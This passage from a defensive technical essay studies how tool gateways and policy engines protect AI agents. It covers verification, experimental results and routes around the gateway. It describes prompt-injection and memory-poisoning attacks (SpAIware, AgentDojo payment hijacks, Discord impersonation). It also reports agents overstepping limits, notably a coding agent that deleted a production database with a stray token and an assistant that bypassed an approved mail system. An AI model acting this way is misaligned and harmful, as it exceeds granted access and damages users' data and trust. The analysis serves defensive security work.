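| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan treats as trusted | An instruction hidden in the account record can reach the model before there is a fence |

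The first row shows that a broken assumption can invalidate the proof of a guarantee without causing a leak. If the model can rewrite the plan, the theorem no longer applies, but this particular attack still fails because the fetching tool remains unavailable after the email arrives.

Even a short delay in locking a tool after a mediated read can break a security guarantee. Dongol compares three agents that differ in when they lock their sending tool. The first reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and then locks the tool, so an injected call can send the secret just before the lock. The second locks the tool between the two reads, but it can still leak private data left in memory from earlier work. Only the third, which locks the tool before reading the email, is secure against every injected call.

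A refusal can leak information by repeating the contents of the refused call. It can also reveal a private setting, such as one that determines whether the agent may use a certain internal tool. If an injected instruction makes the agent try the tool, an attacker who sees whether the monitor refused learns the setting. The support company could have this problem if its agent tells a customer that it was not allowed to do something.

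The fresh-sessions assumption has failed in a real product. In the SpAIware attack, a web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. Dongol models a fence that restores the image tool at each new session and treats saved memory as part of the session. The fence fails because the new session loads the saved instruction while the image tool is available. Treating the memory as untrusted content closes this leak because loading it then withdraws the image tool.

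Complete mediation is the same as A1, and trusted channels overlap with A3 and A7. Silent denials and limited observation have no counterpart among the eight assumptions, which concern what the attacker can do rather than what the attacker can see. If P includes keeping customers' data secret, the company has to add both to its list.

### Adding up the risk

The conditional form also gives a limit on the chance of a breach. If A1 to A8 and M are all true, P holds and there is no breach. Every breach therefore involves at least one failure, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound:

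Pr(breach) ≤ Pr(A1 fails) + … + Pr(A8 fails) + Pr(M errs)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight assumptions has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the mechanism has a 0.1% chance of making an error that matters. The bound is 8 × 1% + 0.1% = 8.1%. If the company replaces its policy engine with a perfect one, the bound falls to 8.0%. If it instead reduces one assumption's chance of failing from 1% to 0.1%, perhaps by removing every network route around the gateway, the bound falls to 7.2%.

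Work on the assumptions looks more valuable in these figures because I chose a mechanism that was already good. With a hastily written policy engine that has a 5% chance of a serious error, the bound is 13%, and a perfect engine would lower it to 8%. A company needs some idea of which terms are large before deciding where to focus. It can learn little about terms this small from a year without incidents, since a 1% risk usually produces no failure in a year.

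The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it can be well above the true risk. If the nine failures in the first example were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 7.8%. If the eight assumptions could fail only together, through one stolen administrator password, the chance would be at most 1.1%, and the mechanism's 0.1% would be a noticeable share of that. A failure also doesn't always lead to a breach, as the unused copy line showed.

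The bound can also be useless. In the deployment where Kodathala left the agents' built-in shell and web tools switched on, A1 was false from the start, so its term was 100% and no improvement to the gateway could bring the bound below that. The true risk can also exceed the calculated bound, because the sum omits any assumption that nobody thought to list.

### What machine-checked proof adds

A machine-checked proof mainly reduces the last term of the sum, the chance that the mechanism errs. Cedar, the policy language in the gateway design of Millstone and colleagues, shows how much work this takes. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team based mostly at Amazon Web Services wrote Cedar's engine twice. They wrote a short, readable model in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and production code in Rust that is about nine times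 as long.

The team proved that the Lean model denies any request that matches a "forbid" rule or matches no "permit" rule, and that the order in which it considers the rules doesn't affect the decision. The team also proved that Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use, never accepts a policy that could later cause a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. This matters for security because Cedar skips any rule that produces an error while it is deciding a request, so a "forbid" rule with a misspelled field name could forbid nothing. The validator prevents this only if requests have the structure that the policy's schema describes, so the guarantee depends on whatever builds the requests, which in a gateway is the connector.

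Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because the inputs that trigger it are rare.

The proofs do not cover the Rust code. To check that the Rust code matches the model, the team generates millions of random policies and requests, runs both versions on them, and compares the answers. It also tests some properties of the Rust code directly. Together these tests found 21 bugs. In one case the Rust code accepted a form of internet address that the model rejected, and in another the two versions measured string length differently.

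The tests missed other bugs, and Disselkoen and colleagues list nine of them. In one, the Rust code mishandled the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which many access rules rely on. The team fixed this bug before it released Cedar as open source. Until the fix, the production code could give a wrong answer even though the proofs about the model were true.

#### Running the verified code itself

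*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, avoids much of this gap by running its Lean code in the live system. The compiled Lean core checks each call before Python code invokes the tool. In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once, at an address from a designated directory. The core tracks where the message body came from and counts attempts to send it. An attempt uses up the permission even if the mail tool then fails, so an injected instruction to retry cannot produce a second email.

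The verified core still relies on unverified parts. Python code translates the policy, carries calls to and from the core, and invokes the tools, and it must invoke exactly what Lean checked. The Lean compiler must also work correctly, the tools must have only their declared effects, and the directory must return the right address. Shivakumar and colleagues state that none of their results verifies the complete integration. To demonstrate one way it can fail, they registered a deletion tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The core applied its rules correctly, but the tool's description was false, which is a failure of A2.

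Agenra can also prove that a policy change preserves every task the agent could complete before. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, under separate permissions, and someone widens the permission for B to cover both files. The agent can now delete A twice, but it may be unable to delete both files, because deleting A first can use up the only permission that covers B. In a test on 51 policy changes written for the purpose, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every earlier task and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, allowing two emails instead of one preserves every earlier task but also lets the agent send a second copy of the report.

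#### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that already had machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data consistent across several computers. After more than eight months of testing and code review, the researchers had found 16 bugs:

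| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A line break inside one client request made the server run several commands |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the tools could let an incorrect program pass |
| Specification | 2 | A check intended to detect inconsistent data could never fail |

The study found no mistakes in the verified protocols, while comparable systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so proof had evidently worked where the developers applied it. The bugs it did find came from false assumptions about what surrounded the verified code, for example that the network never loses or duplicates a message, or that one read from a connection returns a whole request. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

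One specification bug shows how hard it can be to say what P should be. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to remove its protection against executing a duplicated request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included that protection, so a user who expected it would have relied on a property that nobody had proved.

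Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search concentrated on source code, so it may have missed bugs in other trusted parts. The pattern is still relevant to agent gateways, whose connectors occupy a position similar to that of the connecting code and specifications in these systems. Those parts typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools aimed mainly at them, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A gateway's connector could have a bug like the line-break one, where the checked part of the system receives one request but the part that acts on it carries out several. A company with a verified policy engine would probably do well to test its connectors next.

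Engineers can sometimes extend a proof to cover what was previously an assumption. *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, points to work that connects a verified program to a verified operating system, so that users no longer have to assume the operating system is correct. But it says that proof cannot remove some assumptions, such as the description of what the attacker can do. Configuration is another difficulty. In the paper's case study, each computer in a ring must start with the address of the next one. Scripts or people usually supply such settings, and the proof that the program is correct does not show that they supplied the right address.

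## What is protected when the assumptions hold?

Experiments on OBPE, HCP and aiAuthZ, three of the designs compared earlier, give some idea of what the support company would get from its gateway if A1 to A8 all held. The experimenters supplied most of the trusted environment themselves. They sent the agent's calls through the gateway, provided connectors meant to describe those calls accurately, and gave the gateway the caller's identity.

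### Limiting what an agent can see and change

OBPE combines the data owner's policy with a narrower policy for each agent. Once a rule in the owner's policy permits a call, further restrictions in either policy can only make the decision stricter.

Suppose the owner policy lets agents list tickets and see six fields of each. The support agent's own policy names four fields, three of which are on the owner's list, so the agent sees those three. If both policies cap the number of tickets, the lower cap applies. If both filter the tickets, a ticket has to pass both filters. Write T(S) for the set of exchanges that an owner policy S allows, and T(S, P) for the set allowed once an agent policy P applies as well. Millstone and colleagues prove that

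T(S, P) ⊆ T(S)

and that the order in which the gateway considers the matching rules makes no difference. An engineer who writes a careless policy for the support agent therefore can't give it anything the owner withheld. The proof covers one call at a time and relies on conditions much like A1 to A8. It does not cover what an agent might work out from several calls together.

Millstone and colleagues measured the effect on 71 tasks they wrote for simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. They tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) in 17 combinations of model and protection, running each task three times per combination, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between an agent with six data-handling rules in its prompt and the same agent behind the gateway.

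A trial counted as a trace failure if the logs showed that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through in the backend. A trial counted as "safe-useful" if it had no trace failure, the agent used the expected tools, and a judge model found that the agent had done the permitted work without revealing a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

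| Outcome | No rules, no gateway | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change in the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

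The prompt rules made the agents disclose less in their answers but had little effect on what they read or changed. The gateway acted before data reached the model or a change reached the backend. Some scenarios had many more variants than others, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the gateway's effect with each scenario weighted equally. With this weighting, the gateway reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised safe-useful completion by 21.8 points. With a second judge model, the gain in safe-useful completion was 19.1 points.

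Task fulfillment fell from 79.1% to 60.9% behind the gateway, but the 71 tasks included 10 where the policy was supposed to refuse the request and two where it was supposed to hold the call for approval. The judge counted none of these 12 as fulfilled behind the gateway, while an agent without the gateway could get credit for carrying out a forbidden request. Fulfillment was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the gateway was supposed to filter or mask something, and 90.0% on the five where it was supposed to let everything through unchanged. Five tasks are too few to show how often such a gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

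Much of the protection came from changing the content of exchanges. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 38% of trials were free of trace failures when the agent had only the prompt rules. Adding controls on whole calls and whole records raised this only to 46.7%, because a permitted record can still contain a field that the agent should not see. Removing such fields raised it to 69.4%, masking other fields and guarding writes raised it to 88.6%, and finally masking patterns such as passwords inside free text raised it to 100%. A gateway that only allows or blocks each call would not have prevented many of these failures.

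Reviewing the agent's answers was much less effective. Millstone and colleagues tried a second model that could replace an unsafe answer before the user saw it. Trials of this setup with Sonnet still had a 58.6% trace-failure rate, because the agent had already read the data or made the change by the time the second model checked its answer.

The experiment didn't fully meet its assumptions. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated backend mishandled a search after the gateway had added the policy's filter to the agent's. In 65 of those trials it searched more broadly than it should have, violating A8. Leaving out all 116 trials reduces the estimated effect only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

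### Blocking calls that nobody granted

The HCP experiments focus more narrowly on authorization. Before a call runs, HCP determines which resource the call would touch, whatever the caller says, and checks for a current grant that matches the caller, the operation and that resource. A person's approval cannot replace a missing grant. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* sets out eight such rules and tests whether protection depends on them or on HCP's architecture. For the test, its author built a second controller, a gateway with an ordinary access control list, which enforces the same eight rules but shares none of HCP's policy code.

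A script, not a model, attempted 18 violations and 25 legitimate workflows. The violations included reading data through someone else's handle and reusing an old approval. Both controllers blocked all 18 violations and completed all 25 workflows. With no authorization, every violation succeeded. Lighter controls, which scanned tool descriptions and asked an operator to approve risky actions, let 11 violations through when the operator approved everything. When the operator declined everything, three violations still succeeded and only 14 of the 25 legitimate workflows finished.

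The author also removed HCP's checks one at a time. Without grant matching, six of the 18 violations succeeded. None succeeded without the check on which resource a call would really touch, but a test written specifically for that check then exposed an unauthorized read. The perfect score on the 18 cases therefore gave no evidence that this check worked.

Live models provided a less scripted test. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents do office tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems while an attacker plants instructions in what they read. On 24 of its tasks, the attacker's text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 sessions, and the model never tried to follow the instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running without a controller, achieved the attacker's goal in four sessions. In one it transferred money to the attacker, and in another it sent a colleague a phishing link.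 DeepSeek attempted such goals again with the controllers in place. The gateway blocked all seven calls it received that were aimed at those goals, and HCP blocked all three that it received.

Both controllers reduced task completion even when there was no attack. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 of the 24 tasks directly, 16 behind the gateway and 17 under HCP. On 24 fresh tasks with three other models, again without an attack, direct runs succeeded in 68 of 69 scored sessions, compared with 60 of 68 behind the gateway and 59 of 67 under HCP.

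These losses come partly from how strictly the grants were written. Each controller allowed all reads, but only those changes that the benchmark's model solution makes, with the same values in the important fields. The controllers refused 241 changes across the two sets of tasks. Of these, 219 differed in substance from every comparable step in the model solution, and only one was demonstrably equivalent. Some of the 219 may still have been acceptable to the user, who might not mind a slightly different meeting time. The support company would have no model solution to copy, so its grants would probably be looser and would let through more changes, both harmful and legitimate.

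Speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds without it. But it keeps every task and audit entry in memory, which came to 7.7 MB after 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 MB for the gateway.

### Tying a call to the person who asked

aiAuthZ uses users' signed messages to check whose request the agent is carrying out. Each signature covers the user, the session, a digest of the message, the time, and a random number that the gateway accepts only once. By default the gateway rejects a message whose time is more than five minutes off. For each tool call, the policy then asks whether the user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the tool has reached its rate limit.

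In the test of 15 models mentioned earlier, Kodathala ran each of the eight attack scenarios five times per model and counted a scenario as an attempt if the model made the dangerous call even once. One model, Qwen3 Max, completed only four scenarios because of limits at its provider. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model reached a tool. The gateway's decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

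This result follows almost directly from the set-up. The policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and the experiment identified every caller as somebody else, so the gateway had to refuse. Kodathala acknowledges this but values the uniformity, because a company can change models without changing which calls get through. A related test hid one malicious instruction in an otherwise harmless log of up to 48,000 tokens. Some models that refused the instruction in a short log obeyed it in a longer one, but the gateway blocked all 12 attempts at every length because it doesn't read the log.

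A better test of the signatures used nine cases reconstructed from recorded agent incidents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of a call blocked four. In the other five, an outsider posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner needs. A policy that can't tell the two people apart has to let both use the tool or block both. Kodathala wrote the reduced version for the comparison, so the result shows what checking identity adds to this design, but not how the design compares with other products.

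On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the useful part was a list of known payees. Two models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, made seven calls in the attacker's favour, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text in the prompt, let two of 20 attacks succeed with one of the models. But the payee list also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

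### What a zero means

Several of these results are zeros, and it is tempting to read them as a failure rate of zero. A small test can't support that. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the same problem in medicine, where a few patients try a new therapy and none has a bad reaction. If the true rate of bad reactions is π, the chance of seeing none among n independent patients is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to a chosen level α:

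(1 − π)ⁿ = α, so π = 1 − α^(1/n)

For a 95% limit, α is 0.05. With the 18 violations in the HCP test,

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153

A controller that failed against 15% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all of 18 randomly drawn attacks. With eight scenarios, a controller that failed against about 31% of attacks would have the same chance of stopping them all. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 independent cases without a failure.

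Even the 15% figure is too generous, because the 18 cases were not drawn at random. They were built around known properties, and *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* says they are not independent samples from a population of attacks. Running them again would add little, since a deterministic controller gives the same answers. Attackers don't choose at random either, and will repeat whatever works. It makes more sense to treat the cases as a software test suite, which shows that particular checks work on particular inputs.

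An attack success rate of zero also has to be compared with the rate without the defence. In the follow-up on fresh AgentDojo tasks, none of the three models attempted the attacker's goal in any of 209 decisive tests, and the same was true without a controller. That result reflects the models' behaviour or the weakness of the attack, so it can't be used to judge the controllers. Likewise, no attack succeeded in Kodathala's banking test even without a defence, so the seven blocked calls are better evidence for the gateway than its 0% attack success rate.

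Finally, no trial tested an attack that the threat model excludes. In the most demanding part of the OBPE evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 pressed the agent for up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each reply. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed conversations without the gateway and in 2 of 227 with it. But this attacker worked only through conversation. It had no knowledge of the policy, sent no malformed requests to probe the connector, and could not log in to the gateway's machine. Such a test helps to estimate Pr(M errs) in the previous section's sum, but not the chance that any of A1 to A8 fails.

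### Harms that remain with every component intact

A gateway can apply the written policy perfectly and still let harm through.

#### Permitted calls that combine

The support agent may be allowed to read internal notes on a ticket, write summaries, and email the ticket's customer. If it reads a note about suspected fraud, includes it in a summary and emails the summary, each call is within the rules but the customer learns of the investigation. *ChainCaps* (2026), which proposes a defence against such sequences, calls it "permission laundering" when a value reaches a destination it should not reach because an agent has rewritten it or mixed it with other text.

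In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) observed a live agent exceed what its user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs, even though each step was individually permitted. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combination of actions stopped all the failures.

But Pandey and colleagues also prove that memory of one run is not always enough. In their example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell colleagues which slots in a calendar are free, but not why the others are busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when the same slot contains a confidential interview. Both days are free in both cases, so neither message breaks a rule, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can learn something about the interview from the choice of day.

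The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs, t and t′, much as Dongol's definition of a leak does:

Request(t) = Request(t′) and FreeSlots(t) = FreeSlots(t′) ⟹ Offer(t) = Offer(t′)

Any run satisfies this rule when compared with itself, so a single run never violates it. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation of this rule. The proof does not depend on how the monitor decides, so a more intelligent monitor would not help. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions when they judged them one by one, but recognised the problem when they saw both runs together.

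One solution is to compare runs, though this gives only statistical evidence if the model varies its answers at random. Another is to accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every message once the assistant has read why a slot is busy. The company could also avoid the problem by having the gateway remove the reasons from the calendar before the assistant sees it, provided the assistant can work without them and nothing else in the calendar reveals them.

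#### Text the agent already knows

HCP attaches labels to stored data and checks them when an agent moves that data by its handle. Once the agent has read the text itself, it can pass that text to any call as an ordinary argument, without the label. The HCP study tested this on two real sets of MCP tools (the ChainCaps project's file and web servers, and Microsoft's browser tool Playwright), with 132 combinations of workflow and control in an isolated network. The table gives some of the outcomes.

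| Workflow | Check on each call | Session budget | Handles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret to a web address the agent may use | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret the agent already knew | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a wrong label to a file | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
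| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |

The check on each call stopped only the write to a file the agent had no grant for. It covers whether the agent may write to a destination, but not where the text came from. HCP and the independent gateway behaved the same way here.

ChainCaps uses a session budget, which withdraws permission for certain destinations after the agent has read something sensitive. Because the budget doesn't check the content, it blocked even the secret that the agent already knew, but it also blocked a harmless note. The support agent would constantly have harmless replies blocked, since almost every ticket contains personal details and needs a reply.

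Under the "handles only" arrangement, the agent holds a reference to the secret and never sees the secret itself. The controller compares the secret's label with the destination before moving the contents. This preserved the legitimate work, but it can't protect a secret that the agent learned elsewhere. A variant that refuses to show the agent any classified text also prevents the agent from displaying that text to a user who is entitled to see it. None of the arrangements helped when the label was wrong, which violates A2, the assumption that calls and data are described truthfully.

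#### Values the agent works out

OBPE can guarantee that a removed value is absent from a given reply, but not that nobody will discover the value. In four of 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the agent's answer contained the exact email address that the gateway had withheld. The agent had inferred the address from the person's name and the organisation's usual address pattern, both of which it had seen. In some cases it gave the address while explaining why it would not disclose it. Two of these trials account for the 0.2% in the OBPE results above.

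In another trial the agent could not see email addresses but could still search by them. It asked how many addresses contained "@partner" and got two. It then asked about "yara" and "singh" and got one match for each. Each answer was just a number, but together they revealed parts of the hidden addresses. Designers of statistical databases have known about this problem since the 1970s.

A ban on searching by hidden fields would disable some legitimate policies, because the gateway itself may need a hidden field to decide which records an agent can see. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing to count very small groups, or limiting the number of related queries, but they tested none of these measures. The agent's final answer is harder to control, since it may not pass through the gateway as a tool call.

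#### The user's own authority

The signatures in aiAuthZ do not protect against an injected call that carries the user's own identity, as the injected calls in the banking tests did. Kodathala attributes the blocked calls in those tests to the payee list and says that any policy with the same list would have blocked them.

An attacker can still look for harmful actions that the list permits. The agent might pay a known payee the wrong amount, or pay the same invoice twice if no other rule prevents it. In the support company, an injected instruction could make the agent email a customer at the correct address, through the proper mail server, and tell them to send future payments to a new bank account. The email rule checks the recipient, who is correct, so it would allow the message. Stopping it would require a rule about its content, and Kodathala notes that aiAuthZ does not judge content.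 A fixed template for payment messages would probably help more than a stricter check on addresses.

#### Policies that are wrong or too broad

A gateway cannot check A4, the assumption that the policy matches its owner's intent. If an OBPE owner policy is too permissive, the gateway will still enforce it for every agent that lacks a narrower policy.

Permissions that once seemed reasonable can also become too broad as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security test in which staff gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, without escaping their sandbox. The institute concluded that it had not revisited the risk quickly enough as capabilities advanced, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

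A correct restriction can also mislead. If the gateway hides some of a customer's tickets, the support agent may treat the rest as the full list and report that the customer has no open complaints. A warning that some records are missing would prevent the mistake, but would also reveal that hidden records exist.

Loosening an overly strict policy has its own risks. The HCP study replayed its refused changes under more relaxed rules. Ignoring capitalization in names and addresses changed none of the recorded decisions, but a separate probe showed that this can conflate two different recipients. Approving everything the controllers had refused would have completed four of the attacker's goals. The company could instead hold doubtful calls for a person to decide, but Millstone and colleagues warn that a tired approver may start agreeing to everything. They advise reviewing the policy when the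 number of held calls rises.

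## What if calls avoid the gateway, or it is given false information?

Even if nobody tampers with it, a gateway can apply its rules correctly to every call it receives and still fail to protect the company. Some calls may bypass it. Others may arrive with the wrong recipient, caller or approval, and the backend may do something the gateway never approved.

### Calls that take another route

A1 assumes that every relevant call passes through the gateway. This was false in Kodathala's test with the runtimes' built-in tools left on. The gateway received no call that it could refuse or record.

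A spare mail program on the support agent's machine would open the same gap, and an ordinary refusal might lead the agent to use it, even with no attacker involved. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) describes an assistant whose mass mailing exceeded a recipient limit and failed. The assistant offered to send the messages from the employee's personal mailbox instead, and the employee agreed without noticing that this bypassed the approved system.

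The company can start by removing overlapping tools, but an update or a changed setting may bring them back. Kodathala supplies a conformance check that reads a runtime's configuration and fails if it finds overlapping tools beside the gateway. In a test, the check passed a locked-down configuration and failed one with overlapping tools. Kodathala advises running it automatically as part of software testing, not just once at installation.

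Automatic checks miss some calls, though. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which studies the controls that agent frameworks offer, notes that code analysis can find direct calls to known functions but misses calls inside third-party code and calls to functions that a program selects while running. If developers have to connect each tool to the gate themselves, any tool they forget can bypass it. The paper favors having the operating system restrict network connections, because a tool's process cannot opt out of that.

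Kodathala's network restriction puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit leads to the gateway. A forgotten mail program may still start, but it can't reach the mail server.

Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep credentials only on the gateway. The agent's call contains a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real password after allowing the call. This is stronger than hiding a tool because no program on the agent's machine can log in to the mail server without the password. If the company relied on hiding tools instead, the mail server would still accept a request from any program that presented the password, so the company would have to find every program on the machine that can send a request, including any the agent might write itself.

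In April 2026, a coding agent working for the software company PocketOS used a stray access token to delete a production database at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, explains that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent the deletion command straight to Railway's programming interface. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it had decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

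Taking a "delete database" tool away from this agent would not have prevented the deletion, since any program that can send a web request could use the token. A token limited to the work it was made for would have prevented it. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its set-up process didn't make clear which kind to choose. Railway later recovered the data.

Withholding credentials doesn't stop harmful actions that don't require them. An agent that has read a ticket could post the ticket's contents to a public website that accepts anonymous messages, so the company also needs the network restriction.

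The remaining routes also need to be counted. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a tool gateway inside an operating system. The paper withdraws an earlier claim that the system checked all 123 paths, because a rebuilt test found 59 paths from agents to the system and only 43 of them went through a check. Coverage was complete for MCP tools but not for ordinary system calls.

#### Agents inside other companies' software

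Some agents run on machines that the company doesn't control. Salesforce, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models inside what it calls its Trust Boundary. If the support company used such an agent, it could read customer records and write comments on cases without sending anything across the company's network. As The Hacker News points out, such an agent's tools are the application's own features, so a gateway elsewhere has nothing to inspect. The company also can't isolate the agent's machine or take away its internal credentials.

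The company can use the application's permission settings and any hook that the host provides. Microsoft provides one in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, that lets an outside system approve or block a tool call before it runs. According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, Copilot Studio sends that system a request every time the agent considers using a tool. The company supplies the policy engine, while Microsoft keeps the enforcement point. A1 then depends on Microsoft's software to send every call and enforce every decision.

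When the feature appeared, the outside system had one second to answer, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025). That is enough time to compare a recipient with a ticket, but not for a supervisor to consider a refund. The company would have to block the refund and have the agent try again after approval. It should also find out what Copilot Studio does if no answer arrives in time.

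### Calls that mean something else to the backend

A2 requires the connector to describe each call truthfully, and copying the arguments exactly may not be enough. Suppose the support agent is allowed to attach any file from a folder of public documents, and somebody has placed a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to the payroll in that folder. The connector reports a path in the public folder, and the policy engine allows the call. The mail software then follows the link and attaches the payroll.

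Web and email addresses cause similar trouble, because two programs can read the same string differently. The usual remedy is to convert every value to one standard form before checking it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), that does this. ASU turns file paths into absolute paths, rejects web addresses that contain a username, and gives email addresses a single encoding. It also refuses any argument that the tool's description doesn't list, so an unexpected copy line on an email can't get through unchecked.

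Conversion helps only if the backend acts on the same form. ASU can resolve symbolic links when its own machine carries out the call, but a gateway without access to the backend's files can't resolve them. Conversion can also remove details that matter. In an example from Fatmi, Faramesh gives three versions of an email the same standard form, although the text of one ends with an extra space. Losing that space makes no difference to an email but could change a password or a file name. If the backend receives the standard form instead of the original, it at least acts on what the policy engine checked.

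HCP relies on the connector, rather than the caller, to identify the resource. Otherwise a caller could name a note it is allowed to read while the call fetches a different one. The unauthorized read reported in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* happened this way when the caller's suggestion took precedence.

A tool call can also contain too little information for any connector to use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. If the support agent used webmail this way, the call would describe a click at some point on the screen, and the email rule would have no recipient to check. The paper points to ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests that the clicks produce. Using this approach, the support company would check the request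 that submits the message, where the recipients should appear.

#### Facts that change after the check

A description that is true when the gateway checks it can become false before the backend acts on it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the attachment example, the gateway might open a file, find only an invoice and approve the email. If somebody replaces the file before the mail software reads it, the customer receives a file that the gateway did not check.

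Agents provide many openings for this because the model often reads something in one call and relies on it in a later one. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was unchanged. The count does not measure how often an attacker could make such a change. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

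Much of the delay comes from the model, which interprets the first result before making the next call. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of calls into single tools, which cut the average delay in simulated Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their automatic detector, which used only tool descriptions, found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences.

Shortening the gap makes an attack harder but still possible. In the attachment example, the gateway could close the gap by copying the file, checking the copy and sending that same copy. For a change to a customer's record, the backend could compare the record's current version number with the one the gateway checked and refuse the change if they differ. The backend has to make the comparison and the change as one operation, or the record could be altered between the two steps.

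### Calls in somebody else's name

A3 is the assumption that the caller's identity comes from a source the agent cannot alter. Without it, a display name can be enough to impersonate someone. Kodathala and colleagues recount a red-team exercise in which an outsider changed his name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. The agent accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

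The signed messages in aiAuthZ are meant to prevent this. Suppose Dana, a supervisor at the support company, may issue refunds through the agent and other staff may not. Her request goes through these steps:

1. Dana's software computes a code from her secret key and five items: her user name, the session, a digest of her message, the time, and a random number called a nonce. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message.
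2. The gateway compares the time with its own clock and, by default, rejects a difference of more than 300 seconds.
3. Using its own copy of Dana's key, the gateway recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two codes differ.
4. It looks up the nonce in a list of those already used and records it in the same operation. A captured message therefore fails if somebody sends it again, even within the 300 seconds.
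5. The first verified message ties the session to Dana, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Her latest verified message becomes the active one for a limited time.
6. Each tool call must include the active message's identifier. The gateway then applies Dana's permissions to the call.

If another employee has the agent work on a ticket that says "Dana has authorized this refund", the gateway applies that employee's permissions rather than Dana's and refuses the refund.

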